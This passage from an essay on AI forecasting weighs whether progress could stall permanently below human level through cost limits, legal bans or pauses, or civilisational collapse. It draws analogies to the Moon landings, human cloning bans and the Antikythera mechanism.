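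If these forecasters are right, AI won't stall below the human level. If it does stall, their forecast gives little idea how long the stall would last, because it extrapolates from recent progress, which would have stopped. The probability that such forecasts give to much later dates is more relevant. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it spreads its probabilities over many later years partly because it expects computing and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly by then. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also expected this slowdown, not counting the effect of research done by AI. If AI has not reached the human level by the early 2030s, the search for new ideas will probably also be speeding up less.

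### Cost, law and collapse

Forecasts often set aside the causes most likely to make a stall permanent. Respondents to a 2011 conference survey were told to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress, and Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The existence of the human brain is no reason to ignore either possibility. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that such causes would make a stall permanent, and otherwise a 5% chance each year that it ends, should raise the 10% to 24% after 20 years of stall.

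Cost could stop people from repeating even something they have already done. Astronauts landed on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972, which is stronger proof that Moon landings are possible than birds were for aircraft or brains are for machine intelligence. Nobody has walked there in the 54 years since, mainly because no government was willing to pay enough. AI spending can't grow at recent rates for long. If this year's $600 billion doubled every year, it would exceed the world's annual economic output within eight years.

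Reaching a spending limit would not make a stall permanent as long as computing got cheaper or methods improved. The danger is that people would stop trying, because Laplace's guarantee of eventual success holds only if the trials continue. In the example where the hazard rate starts at 1% and research effort shrinks by 10% a year, the chance that the stall ever ends is less than 10%.

A law or treaty could also stop research that physics allows. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, showed that scientists can clone an adult mammal, but 30 years later there is no confirmed case of a cloned person. Many countries ban cloning people, most people dislike the idea, and few would gain from it. AI research would be harder to stop because its potential profits and military uses are enormous. According to 80,000 Hours, more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a call for ways to manage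 the speed of development, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis want the world to be able to coordinate a pause. These proposals are meant to allow more time, not to end AI research permanently.

A permanent ban would get harder to enforce if people kept finding better methods. If methods kept improving threefold a year, as they have recently, matching a given system would take about 59,000 times less computing after a decade. A hundred gaming GPUs could then train a system equal to Grok 4 in about ten days. To last, a treaty would have to restrict research into methods as well as large data centres, and governments would have to keep enforcing it after the people who negotiated it were gone.

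People could also lose the ability to do the research. Advanced chips depend on complex machines that only one company makes, and on factories concentrated in a few countries. A nuclear war or a severe pandemic could destroy the factories or kill the people who know how to run them. Written knowledge might not be enough to start again quickly. About two thousand years ago, Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, a bronze calculator that used dozens of gears to predict eclipses. No surviving device of similar complexity appears until the astronomical clocks of medieval Europe, more than a thousand years later.

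Those skills came back because people were still there to develop them. If humans died out during a stall below the human level, the machines they left behind could not finish the research.
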